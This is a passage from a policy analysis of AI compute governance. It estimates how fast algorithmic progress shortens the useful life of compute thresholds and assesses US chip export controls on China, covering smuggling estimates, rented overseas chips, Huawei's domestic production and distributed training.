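If each of eight features has a 1 in 64 chance of matching perfectly, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (63/64)⁸, or about 12%. The evidence is weaker still because encryption and computers hardly count as two independent cases. Both were under American export controls in the 1990s, the same department ran those controls for a time, and the same fall in chip prices undermined them. Fissile material is in the comparison because controls on it are famous for having lasted, which is the original selection problem in reverse.

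Forecasts written in advance are better evidence because nobody could fit them to the outcome. In 1995, Goodman and colleagues forecast that computers whose spread nobody could control would pass 16,000 MTOPS before 2000. This was if anything too cautious, since clusters alone went well past that figure by 1999. Blaze and colleagues' 1996 rule for key lengths has held up for three decades. Both forecasts were based on prices and the pace of hardware improvement. Kennedy instead tried to predict how many governments would choose to build a nuclear bomb, and was wrong twice.

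## Falling compute requirements and the life of a threshold

A compute threshold, like the MTOPS limits of the 1990s, is a fixed number in a field that keeps improving. Ansari notes that the computation used to train leading models has grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Faster computers are only part of the difficulty, because algorithmic progress means that the best model someone can train just below a given threshold also gets better every year.

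### How long a threshold lasts

Algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations needed for a given result. Better hardware reduces the price of each operation, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Only algorithmic progress can bring a capability below a threshold, because the threshold is measured in operations, regardless of their price. Cheaper hardware then lets more people afford to train the model.

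Suppose the computation needed for a capability falls *g*-fold a year. A *k*-fold fall then takes

ln k / ln g years

where ln is the natural logarithm. Consider a capability that first needs 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the American state laws. The time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough, a 100-fold fall, is about 4.2 years if requirements fall 3-fold a year and about 1.1 years if they fall 60-fold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives 3 and 60 as the ends of the range of published estimates.

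Some people want to ban training above a threshold, not just regulate it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, four of which name a limit. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit those above 10²⁵, and the other two would allow up to 10²⁷. If research continued at its present pace, a capability that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP would take one to four years to fall within a 10²⁴ limit. A limit of 10²⁴ would last 6.3 years longer than a limit of 10²⁷ if compute requirements fell at the slow rate, and 1.7 years longer if they fell at the fast rate.

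A reporting rule set at 10²⁶ FLOP covers the same capability for less time. A model that needs exactly 10²⁶ FLOP today will fall below the threshold with any improvement in methods. One that needs ten times as much will fall below it in about two years at the slow rate of improvement, or seven months at the fast rate.

The cost of training falls too. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity and the chip rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million and 10²⁴ cost about $1.4 million. Four years of falling hardware costs would reduce the second figure to roughly $500,000, which far more organisations could pay.

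*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 tests into a single scale of ability. On that scale, better methods add about 0.3 points a year at constant training compute, though the figure could be from 0.1 to 0.5. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56 points. At the central rate, a developer below a fixed compute threshold could make an improvement of that size in about two years without using more compute.

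### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The low figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They started from a known formula for the prediction error of a model with *N* adjustable numbers, trained on *D* pieces of text:

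error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. The formula represents progress by increasing the effective values of *N* and *D* at steady exponential rates. A model from 2020 then behaves like a larger model from 2015 that was trained on more text. The rates that best fitted the data imply that the required computation falls 3-fold each year.

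Anson Ho, the study's lead author, has since criticised its assumptions in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The formula treats all laboratories as having equally good methods in any given year, which is wrong. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the study's estimate. With updated data, the study's 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, which includes nearly all the estimates under debate.

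The high figure comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025), which addresses a different question about models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, Scher found the first model to reach it and the later models that reached it with less computation, then measured how quickly the minimum computation fell. The median was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores Scher trusted most was 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title. Results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

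Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly others can repeat a result with less computation. Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the best result a given amount of computation can achieve. Catch-up is probably faster because followers know that the result is possible and may be able to copy the methods or use distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Unlike the 2024 study, Scher also included gains from post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

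One of Scher's examples compares two models from the Chinese Qwen family. The second came out seven and a half months after the first and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate equivalent to a 40-fold fall in a year. But the newer model writes much more text before answering, which makes it more expensive to run.

A commenter on Scher's post objected that the result depended on two models whose developers had made up for poor methods with a lot of compute, so almost anyone could match them with much less. Scher removed both and got a weighted average of 44-fold and the same median. The commenter accepted this but still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because developers increasingly prepare their models for the benchmarks. Like the commenter, I would trust the median more than the average because a few unusual models can't move it much.

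Which rate applies depends on what the threshold is for. The catch-up rate is the right measure for a rule meant to keep covering a capability that somebody has already reached. If a treaty stopped everyone from exceeding a cap, followers would have no new, stronger models to learn from, so progress would probably be closer to the frontier rate. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, as Epoch AI notes, but does not by itself provide abilities beyond that model's.

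Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to measure progress at the frontier and excluded distilled models. They first estimated how much extra computation improves a model when its developer changes nothing else, then attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. Their central estimate of progress from better methods is 6-fold a year. The first step relied on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, and the estimate ranged from 4-fold to 20-fold depending on which generation of Llama they used.

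Controlled experiments give lower figures. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular improvements, extrapolated the results to 2023 computing budgets, and estimated 2.1-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and found 1.57-fold a year.

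| Source | What it compares | Annual fall | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models built with each year's public methods and data | 1.57-fold | 10.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Leading models on many benchmarks | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
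| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all stages of training | 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| Scher, median | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| Scher, weighted average | The same | 57-fold | 1.1 years |

Prices offer a rough check on these rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running a model to reach a fixed benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and in an Epoch AI article this September, David Roodman and Lynette Bye put the fall in the price of AI at 13-fold. These figures also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers, and they cover running models, not training them. They fit a rate of several-fold a year better than the rates at either end of the table.

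### Gains that appear only at scale

The formula uses the same *g* for everyone, but an improvement may help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that halves the computation needed at 10¹⁵ FLOP and cuts it a thousandfold at 10²⁵.

Gundlach and colleagues found something like this when they compared the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Most of the other improvements they tested saved less than half the computation, and the saving did not grow with scale.

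Extending these trends to 2023 budgets gives a total compute saving of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. The first two changes therefore explain most of the measured progress over that period, and both produced these savings because developers kept buying more computing power.

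The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues applied the results to budgets more than 100,000 times larger. The experiments also did not test better data, which Patel and Han found mattered more than model design. Newer datasets cut the computation needed 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while newer designs and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, not the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two savings. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap, with a combined gain of 7.9-fold where the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold.

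If Patel and Han's result holds for larger models, data is one of the things that make a compute threshold less effective over time. Their datasets are public, so anyone can use them. They doubt that the result fully holds for larger models, because a small model has little capacity for poor data, while a large one can absorb almost anything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise lists measurements at several scales among the data that researchers still need.

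Small developers gain less from new methods because the gains depend on scale, so a very low threshold should last longer than the headline rates imply. This dependence also makes past rates a poor guide to future ones. Developers have already adopted the transformer, and another 100-fold fall in compute requirements may need another invention of that importance.

### Whether limiting compute slows research

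If new methods need large experiments, a cap on compute would also slow the progress that makes the cap less effective. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this by listing 36 innovations used to pre-train two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Barnett used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate how much computation went into developing it and how fast the inventors' hardware was.

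About half of the 36 innovations could have been developed even under very tight limits, such as the total computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or hardware equal to eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and did not require training a model. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which is 2.5 million times less than the 10²⁶ threshold.

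Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. The count leaves out failed experiments, which papers omit, and later tests of whether an idea still worked in large models, which often used far more compute. But researchers under a cap would probably waste less compute. Barnett also covered only methods that companies had disclosed.

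A bigger problem is that the count gives every innovation the same weight. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that a few matter far more than the rest, and that these may look unimpressive in small tests. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a University of Chicago team for Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. The transformer fits both findings, since eight chips were enough to invent it but nobody could have seen its full value without much larger runs.

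Caps on compute might restrict research more in future. Barnett found that, among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of this kind will need 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s in 2028. Caps at that level might slow research, though they would still be a tenth to a hundredth of the compute that developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

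AI systems that do research could instead make *g* rise over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers, and found that it did in 49% of simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Progress kept accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. If *g* did rise, the threshold-life formula would overestimate a threshold's life, because it assumes that *g* is constant.

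In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as compute. That would mean controlling what people know and publish, which the American government tried with cryptography in the 1970s and could not sustain. Barnett suggests that the task would be easier because few people can advance the frontier, but automated researchers would remove that advantage.

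### Capability added after training

Training compute also misses improvements that people make to a finished model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these "non-model gains" and describe three main kinds:

- inference gains, from letting a model reason for longer or make several attempts;
- systems gains, from giving it tools, or software that divides up a job and checks the results;
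- asset gains, from combining it with something its developer did not have, such as classified data.

Inference gains let a small model do some of the work of a larger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a Qwen model with only four billion parameters that matched o3-mini, a much stronger OpenAI reasoning model, after researchers had it generate many answers and repeatedly combine them. DeepSeek's V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several benchmarks by writing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

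Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If compute requirements fall 3-fold a year, a one-off gain of that size shortens the life of a threshold by 2.1 years, half of the 4.2 years in the earlier example. Scher's figures already include this gain because Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort, so subtracting it from them would count it twice.

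Longer reasoning still uses compute, but the user pays for it with each task instead of the developer paying once. That may not deter someone who wants to do only a few harmful tasks. Scher points to a study in which AI developed working cyberattacks at an average cost of about $24 each. The cost grows for long or repeated work, and Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference might be possible only in large data centres that governments already monitor.

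Systems gains can cost even less. Google's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to programming tools, was the first AI agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. Once someone publishes a successful design like this, others can copy it freely. Most such software adds little, as Goemans and colleagues accept, but a developer can't test every combination before release. Asset gains affect fewer people because few hold the assets. Still, specialised data has sometimes improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

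*Beyond Training* (2026) says that no existing threshold regime places an obligation on inference. It also lists ways to build a leading model while staying below a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. California closes some of that gap by counting fine-tuning toward its threshold, but a rule about training cannot cover what users do with the model afterwards.

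### Thresholds as first filters

Pistillo and colleagues' defence of thresholds as filters still holds despite much of this. A filter has to be easy to apply and catch most of the models that deserve a test, even if it measures danger inexactly. A compute threshold can also be applied before training begins, unlike a test of a finished model. *Beyond Training* accepts thresholds as a useful first screen on these terms, and Goemans and colleagues want to keep model-level rules and add other controls. Most of Goemans's group work at Google DeepMind, whose models those rules cover.

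*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that compute thresholds select the wrong systems. Its example is Ukraine's military, which uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. No plausible compute threshold would cover these. Gupta and Reddie want officials to define the harm they fear and test systems for it directly, with benchmarks that they keep up to date. This is a good argument against using compute as the only test for military AI, but it matters less for a rule about general-purpose models, where someone still has to decide which of thousands of models to examine first.

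A compute threshold needs updating, and its purpose determines whether it should rise or fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that training compute for the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year and that the biggest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. At that growth rate, officials would have to raise a 10²⁶ threshold to 2.5 × 10²⁷ after two years to keep catching only the leading models, which tend to show new abilities first. If they instead wanted to keep catching the same capability, and the compute needed for it fell 3-fold a year, they would have to lower the threshold to about 10²⁵ over the same period, less than 1/200 of the other figure.

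Raising the threshold spares small developers but lets models with capabilities previously considered dangerous go unexamined. Lowering it brings in universities, start-ups and a growing number of harmless models, which the threshold was supposed to avoid. Regulators also can't keep lowering it indefinitely. Barnett writes that if a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

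Officials could not safely write the changes into law years ahead, because estimates of *g* differ too much. They could instead use Scher's approach each year, which is to find the smallest training run that has produced a model with a particular dangerous ability and set the threshold somewhat below it. They would need compute figures from developers below the current threshold, who have no duty to report them.

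## Whether AI chips can still be kept from those denied them

Falling compute requirements matter less to a country that cannot get the chips at all. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips from China. Smugglers have brought some in anyway, Chinese companies have rented others abroad, and Huawei and its domestic rivals make weaker ones. China has had much less success replacing the machines that print chips and the memory that sits beside the chips.

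### From lithography machine to data centre

A chip factory uses lithography machines to print circuits on silicon wafers, then cuts the wafers into processors. A packaging plant mounts each processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), without which the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Server makers build the finished chips into computers, and data-centre companies install thousands of these computers together.

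| Step | Main suppliers outside China | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | One: ASML | None |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT and the smaller XMC, both just starting |
| Making the processors | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | SMIC |
| Designing the chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and others |
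| Running data centres | Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute | Alibaba, ByteDance and others |

The last figure, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, describes the end of 2025. Anyone with enough money can buy chips and open another data centre, but nobody can buy a second ASML. The concentration of data centres is therefore easier to undo than that of chipmaking, even though the figure makes the two look almost equal.

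EUV machines have the three features that Goodman and colleagues found in the most controllable supercomputer parts: small production runs, few sales channels and no ready substitute. ASML sells a few dozen a year, each about the size of a bus, and its engineers help maintain them. By contrast, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. An official could plausibly know where every EUV machine is, but could not know this for every chip.

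A shortage at an early step also limits every later one. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has no EUV machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet ones and has to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

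But controls on early steps take a long time to work. Chinese firms stored more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out only this year, so the control would have taken about two years to have its full effect. These controls also depend on other governments, since ASML is Dutch and two of the three big memory makers are South Korean. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would ban exports to China of all ASML's DUV immersion machines, the most advanced of the older type. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects it to pass by the end of the year.

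### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first of the current chip rules on 7 October 2022. It has changed them repeatedly since, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China |
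| October 2023 | More chips covered, and sales restricted to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory restricted |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets limits for most of the world, but BIS never enforces it |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China; lifted in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 |
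| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for chips going to five more countries |

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these export controls. It sorted countries by how far Washington trusted them, whereas the satellite tiers depend on foreign supply. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each country in the middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

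Today's chip limits use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

Before this year, officials generally refused licences to export such chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls within these limits, but the newer Blackwell generation does not. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and a company may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers. This cap rises as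 American shipments grow, whereas the performance limits are fixed and will go out of date as chips improve.

Reports give different dates for the November rule because BIS filed it for public inspection on 16 November and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. They also differ on what it covers. A subheading in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes it as blocking remote access in five countries, but this combines two requirements.

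The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, "wherever located", if the sender knows that it will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts to users do not count. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. American companies are exempt from this second requirement if they report their shipments.

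Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s. At 40% of capacity, that many chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 38 days but would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The threshold therefore leaves room for a start-up to rent chips, but far fewer than it takes to train a leading model.

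### Smuggled chips

Nobody has counted the chips that reached China illegally. An early estimate from the think tank CNAS, in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) then gave a higher estimate for the same period, equal to about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The highest figure is from SemiAnalysis, a company that sells data on the chip industry. Its *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

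| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 GW | Not given |

Comparing the last row with the others requires converting power into chips. Epoch AI estimates that one large American data centre has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. At that ratio, SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts would power about 950,000. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's 15 million needed over 10 gigawatts, which would raise the figure to as much as 2.2 million. Both results are well above Epoch's central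 estimate, but the SemiAnalysis figure also covers most of another year, in which sales were much larger, so the two may not conflict.

The first three estimates agree partly because they share a method. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed from CNAS to model the resale market inside China. Epoch's other approach starts from allegations in indictments and news reports, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Almost nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, a prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro and a reported shortfall in the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Neither has been proved in court. Epoch then assumes that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate it took partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If they find a tenth, the real total is much higher.

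Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues put the value of suspicious trade in 2026 at $11 billion or more. They also emphasize a comparison with Taiwan's records that is weaker than it sounds. China reports 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan as Taiwan does, but China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it first went, so the figures would differ even if every sale were legal. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, so price is better evidence. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary one costs.

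Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. According to McGuire, Huang gave no clear answer, so the hearing confirmed that chips are being smuggled but did not help establish how many.

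### A constant share of a growing market

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If smugglers take a constant share *s* of sales that start at *Q*, then after *t* years they take

s × Q × 2.5^t

Suppose the share is 3% and *Q* is Nvidia's estimated output for 2026, about 23 million H100-equivalents. The leak is then 690,000 in 2026, 1.7 million in 2027 and 4.3 million in 2028, even if enforcement gets no worse. To hold it at 690,000 a year, officials would have to cut the share to 1.2% in 2027 and about 0.5% in 2028.

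Chip counts can understate this growth. Epoch estimates that smugglers moved about 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025, an increase of two-thirds, but that the total computing power tripled because more of the chips were the more powerful Blackwells.

How much this matters depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep China's total compute well below America's, a steady 3% leak does little harm, since the American total grows just as fast. In an earlier post, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI thought smuggling unlikely to bring in the millions of chips needed to close that gap. But if the aim is to keep a country from ever training a model of a certain size, the absolute amount of compute matters. Gathered in one place and run at 40% of capacity, 660,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in four to five days, and a tenth of them could do it in about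 six weeks. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners, which makes this harder, but export controls can no longer keep China from reaching the American states' reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### Rented chips

Until last month, a Chinese company could legally rent most of the chips it could not buy, provided the chips stayed outside China. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips rented in Southeast Asia. According to TechSpot, Megaspeed builds data centres there with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sells the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

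The scale of this renting was large, though no public figure covers all of it. By one estimate, a single Southeast Asian cluster that ByteDance rents from the American company Oracle was due to reach the equivalent of about 250,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips this summer. At roughly 2.5 H100s each, that is more than 600,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as Epoch's central estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total compute at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, counting smuggled, domestic and rented chips. Epoch's figures imply a total of just under 2 million without the rented chips. Some of the difference must come from method, but both totals are consistent with several hundred thousand rented H100-equivalents.

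BIS could have attached conditions on cloud rental to its chip licences years earlier. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the delay to a judgement that remote access was not yet an imminent threat. That judgement had some merit, because a rented chip is much easier to take back than a smuggled one. The owner can cut off the customer, keeps records of what the customer used, and may be under a friendly government's jurisdiction. The Carnegie Endowment suspects that Chinese companies preferred data centres in Southeast Asia to those in the United States because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home.

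The new rule will test how much of this control still exists. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. A large gap remains in the United States, which under current law may be the safest place for a Chinese company to use restricted chips. A Chinese company can still build a data centre there and use it from abroad, and McGuire adds that the rules do not stop suppliers from selling AI chips to Chinese firms located in the country.

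### Chips made in China

Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. Epoch's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them this year, nearly twice as many as in 2025. That is a quarter of the number Nvidia will produce, but their combined computing power is equivalent to only about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output.

Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's. Its most powerful, the Ascend 950DT, performs roughly half as many operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at the low-precision arithmetic that developers often use to run models. The gap is smaller per dollar. Assuming that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, the B300 is 3.4 times as fast per dollar, and the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. For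 some kinds of inference, memory bandwidth matters more than raw speed.

Huawei also connects more chips together. It plans to sell systems of 8,192 chips this year, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. This is the old clustering approach on a larger scale, and traffic between distant chips still has to pass through shared and possibly congested parts of the network. Huawei does not publish the measurements needed to judge how well its design handles this traffic. Its software is also a handicap. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

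These chips also rely partly on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Of this year's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity, and most of the rest use up the stockpile of foreign HBM. Epoch estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times the domestic HBM supply would raise that to only about 11%.

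Chinese output also includes chips from Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, which are expanding too. But they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory, so their growth would add less to the national total than it seems to.

### Training across many sites

All these estimates concern how many chips someone has. A separate worry is that a developer could spread training over many data centres, each too small to attract attention.

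The obstacle is communication. Ordinary training makes all the chips exchange results after every step. In the formula for 1990s clusters, *N* machines needed T / N + C, where *C* was the time spent exchanging data. If each site trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps before it exchanges anything, the time falls to roughly

T / N + C / H

If several sites train copies of a model with 100 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, a full set of changes is 200 gigabytes and takes about 27 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If a training step lasts 20 seconds, exchanging changes after every step is impractical. Exchanging them every 500 steps, or about once in three hours, would add only 16% to the running time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation, and more sites generally mean more waste.

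Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that training across separate groups of chips works on a small scale. Their method, DiLoCo, matched ordinary training with eight groups of chips while communicating 500 times less, on models of up to 400 million parameters. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than one eight-thousandth of what Epoch estimates for Grok 4, the 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Large companies have trained much larger models by linking their own big data centres with fast private networks, as Google did for its first Gemini models. This gets around the limits of one site's power supply, but each site is still easy to see.

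Spreading training across sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s at 40% of capacity, and more if splitting the work makes it less efficient. Distributed training therefore helps someone who already has the chips avoid notice, but does little for someone who cannot get them. The November rule addresses part of this problem by adding together "linked data centers" that work as a single whole. At 760 H100s per site, 29,000 chips would take 38 sites, which officials would count as one only if they knew the sites were linked.

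### Substitution

The main argument against the controls is that they create the competitor they are meant to hold back. A Chinese developer that could buy Nvidia chips freely would have little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. Without that option, it adapts its models to Huawei's chips and reports faults, which helps Huawei improve the next chip. Epoch thinks this cycle could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest. Huawei's sales are already growing. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion last year to $12 billion, while Nvidia's H200 shipments to China stall. Huang, whose company would profit from selling to China, has made a similar case to President Trump.

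This year came close to testing the argument that looser export controls would slow China's switch to domestic chips, and the results count against it. Washington agreed to consider H200 sales, but Chinese customs officials at first blocked the chips, according to reports cited by TIME. Beijing had also restricted imports of the weaker H20 after the United States allowed them again in 2025. The Chinese government evidently wants domestic chips whether or not American ones are available, so looser controls might not slow the switch much. The earlier controls may have prompted this policy, but if so, lifting them now would not reverse it.

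In the near term, Huawei could sell more chips than it can make. Memory and lithography limit its production, and the controls restrict both directly. More orders give Huawei money and feedback, but they don't enable it to make denser transistors. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Buyers in China have paid one and a half to two times the normal price for smuggled servers, which they would not do if the controls no longer limited supply.

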